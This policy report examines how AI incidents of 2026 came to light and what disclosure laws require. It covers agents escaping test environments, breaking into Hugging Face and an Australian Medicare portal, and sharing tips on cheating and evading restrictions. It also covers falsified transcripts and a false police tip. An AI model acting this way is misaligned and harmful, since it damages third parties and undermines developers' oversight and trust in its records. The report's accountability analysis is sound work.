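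The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them through cities, on motorways and in the hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a laboratory run by California's air regulator.

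Volkswagen had written software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. The university's measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. After the engineers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars that December for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high.

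Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale. The EPA then issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The outside measurement started the investigation, but Volkswagen explained the results only 16 months later, under pressure from a regulator that could block its sales.

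The engineers could also buy or rent a Volkswagen and test it without the company's permission. Testers of AI models often lack this advantage, because outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally unless the developer allows it. Even METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, faced limits on their inquiry.

### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

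A hired auditor can enter a site, but usually with permission from the company that pays her. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test how much this matters (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees (then about $480). Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost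 around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all of them.

The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose about half for a different arrangement. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

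The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to recheck a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants combined, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, centrally paid and rechecked |
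|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old arrangement, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks. A reading just below the limit avoids a penalty and is more believable than a very low one.

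Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had placed them than at plants that had hired them. Incompetence can't explain the difference, because these firms evidently knew how to file an accurate report and did so more often when they had an incentive to.

Plants in the new system then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above it,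 so these plants could avoid those penalties while still breaking the rules.

Plants under the new system were becoming cleaner, but over the two years their auditors reported pollution about 0.10 standard deviations higher than auditors in the old system did. A regulator with only the audit reports would have concluded that the plants under the new system were dirtier.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together in the experiment, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. Part of the estimated fall in pollution is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The plants also had reason to fear an honest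 report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. Honest audits might change little where the regulator never acts on them.

The result still matters for AI because Congress is considering requiring outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers of the most capable models undergo review by independent verification organisations. If each developer could choose and pay its own verifier, the verifier would have much the same reason to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat did.

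### Why inspectors can't do it all

A government inspector avoids that conflict and can demand records that an outside tester would never see. But Gujarat's court introduced private audits because government inspections seemed to have failed. The state's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants.

Inspectors can also become predictable or too trusting. Volkswagen could cheat because its engineers knew exactly which test the regulators would run. Two FAA inspectors had to report a colleague for handling a Southwest Airlines case too leniently. An agency may therefore need to protect staff who report colleagues.

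### Reporting an AI developer in California

California has separate channels for the public and for AI developers' employees. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to the office's portal, where members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Developers submit their legally required reports through the same portal. The form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model.

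A member of the public will often struggle to answer the last two questions. If a software agent breaks into a small company's server, the owner can give the date and describe the damage but may not know which model controlled the agent or whether its developer was testing it.

The law also gives public reports less weight. The office must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, according to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, a legal database. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without names, so it could leave a public report unread and never mention it. State law exempts the reports from public records requests, which protects the people who file them but makes it hard for anyone else to check whether the office followed up.

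SB 53 gives the strongest protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law.

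Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only above a threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Their criticism is fair for dangers that break no rule, but it leaves out the law's protection for reporting violations. An engineer on the safety team who reports that her company skipped an evaluation required by its published framework may be protected even if the model turns out to be harmless. A programmer on another team who reported the same omission would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An employee who used the Office of Emergency Services' public portal might have to as well, since SB 53 doesn't list that office among the recipients of protected reports.

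Large developers must also let these safety employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the reporter every month on its investigation and inform its officers and directors at least every quarter. Internal reporting can get a problem fixed quickly, and it makes it harder for senior managers to claim later that nobody told them. But in a team of four, the details of a complaint may reveal who wrote it, and the company still investigates itself.

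### The federal whistleblower bill

Federal law has no equivalent protection for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report violations of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment and warned the government before the model reached Hugging Face. Existing law might not protect that employee, because private-sector protections generally cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing. The bill would protect the employee if their belief was reasonable.

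The federal AI whistleblower protections that Congress is considering would cover current and former employees and allow six years to file a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They offer no financial reward, unlike the SEC's programme for people who report securities fraud. Protection from dismissal may be enough for someone who wants to stay at the company, but it does less for someone whose whole industry might refuse to hire her afterwards.

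The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on opening debate on that bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The Senate had not begun that debate by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If Grassley's bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The proposal could still pass, since it has sponsors from both parties.

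California's rules could also change. Representative Lori Trahan helped draft the package from which the FRONTIER Act came, and her office says the proposal would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal ones. Employees could gain or lose protections, depending on what Congress included in the federal law.

### Sorting reports and finding evidence

An open channel attracts trivial and malicious reports along with useful ones. Suppose a portal receives 2,000 public reports a year, of which 20 describe a real incident, and officials keep 80% of the real ones and reject 95% of the rest. They would miss four real reports and keep 16, along with 99 others, so only about one in seven of the reports they kept would deserve an investigation. Asking for logs or screenshots would raise that share, but it would also turn away people who saw something serious and saved no evidence.

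A rival company or a former employee with a grudge could file a false report. It makes sense to penalize deliberate lies, but penalties for honest mistakes would deter people who see only part of the operation from reporting. This is why whistleblower laws commonly protect people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were wrong.

Following up on even a good outside report usually means going back to the operator, as with many hospital reports on medical devices, because the operator has the logs, the test results and the staff who can explain them. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. Such an agency would need the legal power to preserve and collect a developer's records, or it would have to rely on the developer's own account.

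The table compares the operator's own report with the five alternatives.

| Reporter | What they can see | Motive | Protection | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Nearly everything, if its staff tell managers | Legal duty, a lower penalty, fear that someone else will report first | Sometimes a safe harbour | Leaves out or plays down what would cost it most |
| Employee | Skipped steps and internal warnings in their own area | Conscience, fear of an accident, a grievance | Confidential channels and laws against retaliation, with gaps | Misses context, or stays silent |
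| Affected party | The harm and its immediate circumstances | Repair, compensation, warning others | Often little, though they usually have less to fear | Blames the wrong cause or company |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract and the client allow | Fees and future work, professional reputation | Weak if the client can replace them | Reports compliance that isn't there |
| Independent tester | How the product performs under the tester's own conditions | Research, publicity, public interest | Depends on the law and on any access agreement | Finds a discrepancy but can't explain it |
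| Government inspector | Records, staff and equipment, for a small sample | Official duty, sometimes a wish for good relations with the operator | Legal powers and a salary that the operator doesn't pay | Misses what was not sampled, or trusts the paperwork |

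## How did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

A hacked company, two independent researchers, a newspaper and the developers helped expose AI incidents in 2026. Most of these incidents involved *agents*, AI models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. An agent that could not finish its task as instructed sometimes worked around the restriction and ended up in somebody else's system. As operators usually do, the developers held the best records of these events, but in several cases their staff did not notice the incident for weeks or months.

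### The Hugging Face breach

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, an intruder moved through part of the systems behind Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The company detected the intrusion itself and had cut off the intruder's access by 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company had recorded more than 17,000 actions and had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the actions, but did not know which model they ran on.

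OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to a test of how well its models could hack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and alerted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

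Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It also lists earlier signs of trouble:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using such a board and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
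- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline, told the maker of the software about the flaw the next day, and let the evaluations resume on 7 July.

The agents got out again on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and it says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at the time how significant the message board was. OpenAI learned of the breach nine days after it began, but some of its staff had known about the behaviour behind it more than six weeks before the attack. A resident inspector at a US nuclear plant could have read an internal entry about the June alert, but OpenAI had no such inspector, and the public learned of the earlier warnings only after the attack.

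### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study risks from AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was published on the same day as OpenAI's report. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

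The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The agreement left out:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident, and whether its planned repairs would work
- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- how the behaviour arose in training
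- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances

OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose the first date because a model gained administrator access to the server that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are reasonable for a study of the attack, but they exclude the signs in May and the days from 16 to 21 July, when OpenAI found out what its agents had done. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told the site that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

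The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They first received about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and they ended up with about 1,300. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where marked in the text.

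The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents analyse most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, although the examples they found were small and obvious tests.

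METR took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem, but METR risks losing access to developers rather than a fee.

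### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent read internal program files and settings. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, and the government described the impact as minor.

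According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of its models' past activity that it had begun after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. Accounts differ about when OpenAI told the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no notification until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), while UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, says the notice came in mid-September.

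Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, settle the matter. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of this sequence from them, in Australian time:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives cybersecurity tips from the public |
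| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the national cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | A minister's team tells the prime minister's office |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the breach public |

So OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, and "mid-September" fits the days when officials confirmed the flaw and reported it to their superiors. Until the briefing on 22 September, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

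The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI had not documented it for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 without telling Australia, and the government had the email for the last 14. The 29 days justify Albanese's complaint about the company's delay, but his own officials delayed disclosure further. A senior official at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

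OpenAI later apologised. *AI Goes Off Script*, an article by Fischer and Presta (2026) for the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that the company admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Wei and Heim propose a quick first notice, which would remove that excuse for waiting.

In mid-September OpenAI had also announced a scheme for disclosing incidents. It promised to publish cases within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer limit had applied to the Medicare breach, counted from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August. OpenAI still decides how much investigation a case needs under the scheme.

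### Visa forms and a false murder tip

In its first major disclosure of the summer, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

On 9 October Anthropic published a second group of incidents, which it had discovered in late September. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It submitted one application in May and 19 in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports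 that Anthropic told the department on 8 October. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

In another case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and claimed it might have information. Its instructions prohibited it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

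Anthropic's report did not name the affected organisations, partly because some had asked not to be named, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Readers learned about the visa forms from the State Department and the press, and about the murder tip from the police as well as from Anthropic. Omitting names protects victims from embarrassment but makes the company's account hard to check.

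### The German wiki, Google and Meta

Researchers and Reuters, rather than OpenAI, made the German wiki case public. From May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, and used it to swap advice on cheating at tasks and avoiding restrictions. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Their report and a Reuters investigation appeared on 4 September.

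The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was strong but circumstantial. About half the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Four people said that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. It also disputes that the agents' activity amounted to hacking, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

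Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Meta made its own disclosure in August. Mission Local lists Meta and Anthropic as companies whose systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, but gives no dates.

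On 20 July, the day before it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had paused a different unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, OpenAI also reported that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The article also says that Transluce, an outside laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that presumably came from OpenAI.

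### The dates compared

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case. "Unknown" means that the public accounts cited here give no date or name.

| Case | Event | Noticed first by | Developer knew | Affected party told | Government told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Exact date unknown | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
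| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Possibly a site moderator, in June | Weeks before 4 September | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI: Medicare | 19 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September, by the government |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | Anthropic | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
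| Anthropic: murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic | Late September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August |
| Google: three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | After a press inquiry, date unknown |

Hoefer distinguishes between when an incident occurs, when the developer detects it and when the developer notifies others. The next table applies this distinction to the cases with enough dates. It includes ranges because some sources give only a month or "late September", taken here as 21 to 30 September.

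| Case | Event to developer's knowledge | Knowledge to notice | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days, by the victim |
| Medicare | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Murder tip | 65–74 days | 7–16 days | 83 days |
| Visa form, May | 113–152 days | 8–17 days | 131–161 days |
| Visa forms, August | 21–60 days | 8–17 days | 39–69 days |
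| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | 96–126 days |

### Who noticed, and how late

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems because it was large and damaging. The Philadelphia police and the Australian government did not notice the incidents on theirs, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the State Department did either. An agent that reads a few files or fills in a form leaves little for a victim to see. The spam filter in Philadelphia worked as intended but did not reveal that an AI model had written the tip. Only the developer was likely to discover such cases, so without self-reports they would probably have stayed hidden.

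The moderator of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages in June and may have taken them for ordinary spam. The researchers found the same pages two months later because they were looking for agents' work and knew how to recognize it.

Detection by an outside company also led OpenAI to find a breach itself. Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack on its systems, and that attack prompted OpenAI to search its old records, where it found the Medicare breach. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have begun the search that August, and Australia might still not know about the breach of its portal.

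The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 81 days to tell them, but for at least 65 of those days it apparently had not found the tip. In the Medicare case, discovery took up to 54 of the 83 days before the email. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten this part of the delay. To shorten it, a developer would have to check its agents' actions soon after each test. This is difficult at the scale involved, as OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs.

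### Why nobody can calculate a reporting rate

It is tempting to use these cases to estimate how honest AI developers are. The reporting rate would be

incidents disclosed ÷ all incidents that occurred

and nobody knows the second number. Suppose the eight cases in the table were the only ones made public. If two others remained hidden, the public would know about 80% of all incidents. If 72 remained hidden, it would know about 10%. The table would look the same either way.

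In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not prove they had had no incidents. Meta and Google have since acknowledged incidents. Public accounts don't show whether any of these had happened by late July, so it is unclear whether the two companies were hiding something at the time.

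Researchers estimate unreported workplace injuries by comparing two lists, but that method would fail for AI incidents. Outsiders can find only incidents that leave traces on the open internet, so their list would miss the same events that developers find easiest to hide. The total also depends on how events are grouped, since the 20 visa applications could be one incident, two or 20.

### Did the companies volunteer?

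In their defence, the companies disclosed most of this without being clearly required to. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out, according to Fischer and Presta, and California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below their state's reporting threshold. OpenAI published a detailed technical report anyway and gave outside investigators more access when they asked for it. METR considers this an excellent precedent. When Reuters exposed the German case, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith, worked with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents.

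Developers that disclosed incidents also faced consequences that a developer staying silent about a similar case would have avoided. Australia announced that its inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and the White House responded to Anthropic's report of 9 October with a public warning the same day.

Critics answer that a company which volunteers information also chooses how much to give and when. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Helen Toner, who heads CSET, called on the company to share far more detail so that others could learn from the incident, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's report a month later was much fuller. But Calvin still saw what OpenAI had known and when as an open question, and the outside investigators had agreed not to pursue that question. The EU's AI Office also judged OpenAI's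 disclosure of the attack insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

The defence is most convincing for the visa forms and the murder tip, because the affected agencies had apparently noticed nothing and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. It is weaker for Hugging Face, which had already announced the attack, gone to the police and found the name of an OpenAI server in its records by the time OpenAI came forward. In the German case, OpenAI reportedly knew for weeks but said nothing publicly until two strangers found the pages.

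## Which incidents must AI developers report by law, to whom and how fast?

A developer deserves less credit for disclosing an incident if the law required it to. According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California's duty began in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. So far, the threshold for reporting has mattered more than the deadline, because it is doubtful that any of the American or European laws covered even the attack on Hugging Face.

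| Regime | What triggers a report | First deadline | Receiver | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in the 24-hour case, police or another suitable authority | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
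| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A state agency | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | The same, for companies that signed the code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As under Article 55 | As under Article 55 |
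| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most | National market surveillance authorities | In practice, mostly from December 2027 |

The maximum fines differ far more than the deadlines. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can impose up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. A fine of this size, unlike California's, could outweigh the lost contracts and lawsuits that a company fears from disclosure.

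### California's four categories

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
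4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

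Three of the four categories therefore require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper for legislators, summarised the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that can require a report before any harm occurs.

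The duty applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only companies with yearly revenue above $500 million face the fine. Under the text on CounselStack, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, whereas a US nuclear operator must keep the regulator informed while an event develops. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES can pass them on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after weighing risks to trade secrets and security.

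### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

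Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have used deceptive techniques, since they got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers. But nobody outside OpenAI knew at the time whether the agents had tried to hide these actions, and the agents may just have used every means available. The condition about evaluations was arguably met as well. The attack happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties.

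Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts. METR's finding that agents had falsified some of their own records makes the case for deception stronger than it was in July. The last condition is also closer to being met than it first appears, because SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model can create a catastrophic risk, and about 700 agents had just carried one out. The state could still reasonably answer that breaking into a website for sharing models says little about the chance of killing 50 people.

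An incident during an evaluation is exempt from reporting only if it falls in the deception category and the evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour in question. If a developer lost control of a model during a test and somebody died, the developer would have to report it. Mission Local overstates the exemption when it describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

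Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the threshold puts events in the wrong order. A developer often can't tell whether an incident shows deception or a higher risk of catastrophe until somebody investigates, and a report is meant to start that investigation. A company that is unsure also has an interest in deciding that one of the conditions isn't met.

A reporting deadline would have made little difference to how soon the public heard from OpenAI. The company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. The required report would also have contained little detail, since the state's form covers only a few basic facts.

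A lower reporting threshold would have mattered more. If the law had required OpenAI to report the agents' message board after the alert of 27 June, the 15-day deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack. A 72-hour deadline would have been 30 June, early enough for an official to ask why the evaluations were still running.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission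 of wrongdoing.

An incident is *serious* if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list is wider than California's because it includes a single serious injury or a large loss of property. But like California's first three categories, it generally covers only harm that has already occurred, so a near miss does not qualify.

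Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines that run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
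| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

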